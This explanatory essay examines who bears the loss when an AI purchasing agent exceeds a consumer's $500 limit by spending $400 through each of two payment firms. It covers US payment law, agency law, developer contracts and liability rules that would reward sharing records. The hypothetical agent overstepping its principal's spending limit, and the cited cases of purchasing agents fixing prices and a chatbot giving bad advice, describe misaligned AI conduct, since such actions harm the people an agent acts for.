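Suppose a consumer tells an agent to spend at most $500. The agent uses two payment firms, and the consumer has set a $400 cap at each. The agent spends $400 through each firm, all on goods that arrive as ordered. Both firms enforced their caps, but the consumer has spent $800, which is $300 over the limit.

Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) discusses similar cases, in which merchants deliver exactly what an agent ordered but the user wanted something else. Wagman argues that no current rule decides whether the loss falls on the user, the model provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment firm. It can't fall on the agent, because US law doesn't let anyone hold software responsible, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains.

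The principal will probably pay in most cases. US debit payments fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the law presumes that a consumer who gave an agent their credentials authorised its transfers, even ones they didn't intend. The Consumer Bankers Association similarly warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes.

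A consumer who keeps $800 of purchases would also struggle to show that the transfer was unauthorised. *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies, and Payment Processors* explains that a transfer is unauthorised only if someone else made it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

Consumers have slightly more grounds to dispute a credit card payment. According to Mondaq, a payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. But a consumer can dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. In this example, the consumer might refuse to accept the last delivery, but couldn't claim that the merchant failed to deliver it as agreed.

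However, *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) argues that AI tools could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same law. Regulation E doesn't specify whether an agent counts as a person with authority to transfer money, and Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, found no guidance on AI agents from the US consumer finance regulator as of November.

Mondaq's reading seems more persuasive when a consumer deliberately gave the agent access and told only the agent about the $500. The bank's position is weaker if the agent found a saved card that the consumer never meant it to use. In that case, the bank can't rely on a contract that makes the consumer liable for more than the regulation allows, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. The consumer also has to report the problem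 promptly. Under the rules published by eCFR, a consumer who waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement can be liable for later transfers that a report would have prevented. Reconciling every month helps the consumer find problems before that deadline.

Regulation E protects consumers' accounts, so a business such as the studio would depend mostly on its contracts and on commercial law.

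The merchant usually has a good defence. A seller can generally rely on a human agent's apparent authority, and a private limit that the seller didn't know about doesn't undo the sale. A merchant that knew the $500 had run out would have a much weaker case.

Courts may not treat software the same way. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, note that the standard legal definition of agency describes a relationship between persons. They argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents and instead use it as a list of problems that software should prevent, for example by controlling which requests an agent can send. Still, businesses can't expect to escape responsibility by blaming their software. Desai and Riedl cite Air Canada, which was liable for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission has taken the same general position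 on companies that use agents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026).

**The agent developer** is the most natural party for the consumer to claim against if its software accepted a $500 limit and then exceeded it. The consumer might claim that the developer broke its contract or sold a defective product, although the developer's terms may limit what it owes. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A business might face two disputes, one with the people its agent harmed and one with its AI supplier. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives the example of purchasing agents that agree on a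 maximum price and expose their owners to antitrust claims.

**The payment firms** each promised to enforce a $400 limit, and they did. A claim against them would be stronger if either had advertised a limit on total spending. They may also never have seen the consumer's instructions, a problem the November panel discussed in relation to banks.

Signed receipts could hurt the consumer here. AP2 aims to give payment networks evidence for deciding who is liable, but it doesn't make that decision. If the receipts show that every purchase met its own mandate, they are good evidence for the firms but don't prove that a $500 total limit existed. The consumer should keep a signed copy of the overall limit and proof that the developer's software accepted it.

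### How liability affects record sharing

Firms have more reason to share records if doing so reduces what they might owe. The effect depends on who bears the loss:

| Who bears the excess | Effect on sharing |
|---|---|
| The principal | The principal wants complete records, but providers gain little from supplying them |
| The agent developer | The developer has a reason to collect every provider's charges, but also to withhold logs that prove its own fault |
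| The payment firm | The firm wants to see other firms' totals before it approves a payment, and may refuse agents whose totals it can't see |
| The merchant | The merchant wants to check the remaining budget before each sale, but small merchants may stop selling to agents |

A rule that makes firms liable only for what they knew could discourage them from sharing information. If a merchant has to refund a sale only when it knew that the budget had run out, the merchant is safer not checking the budget.

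Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears the loss, for example by placing it on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they introduced chips. They made the party that hadn't adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave it a strong reason to upgrade.

An equivalent rule for agents could charge the excess to the firm that failed to report to a shared counter or check it. Suppose the first payment firm reports its $400, and the second approves another $400 without checking. The second firm would bear the $300 excess. If the second firm did check, but the first had never reported its payment, the first would bear the excess. If both firms followed the rules but the counter was wrong, the company running the counter would bear the loss.

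This rule would directly reward sharing, but it couldn't work until firms had a common counter, whereas chip cards already existed when the card companies changed who paid for fraud. Wagman also doubts that the companies now writing payment standards will settle liability among themselves, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

Human approval could even weaken the consumer's claim. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires a person to approve each purchase, according to Wagman. A consumer who approved every payment without noticing the total would find it harder to recover the $300.

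For now, a business that wants protection has to negotiate it. The studio could ask its agent developer or gateway operator to cover any spending above $500, and the contract should name the records used to calculate the excess.
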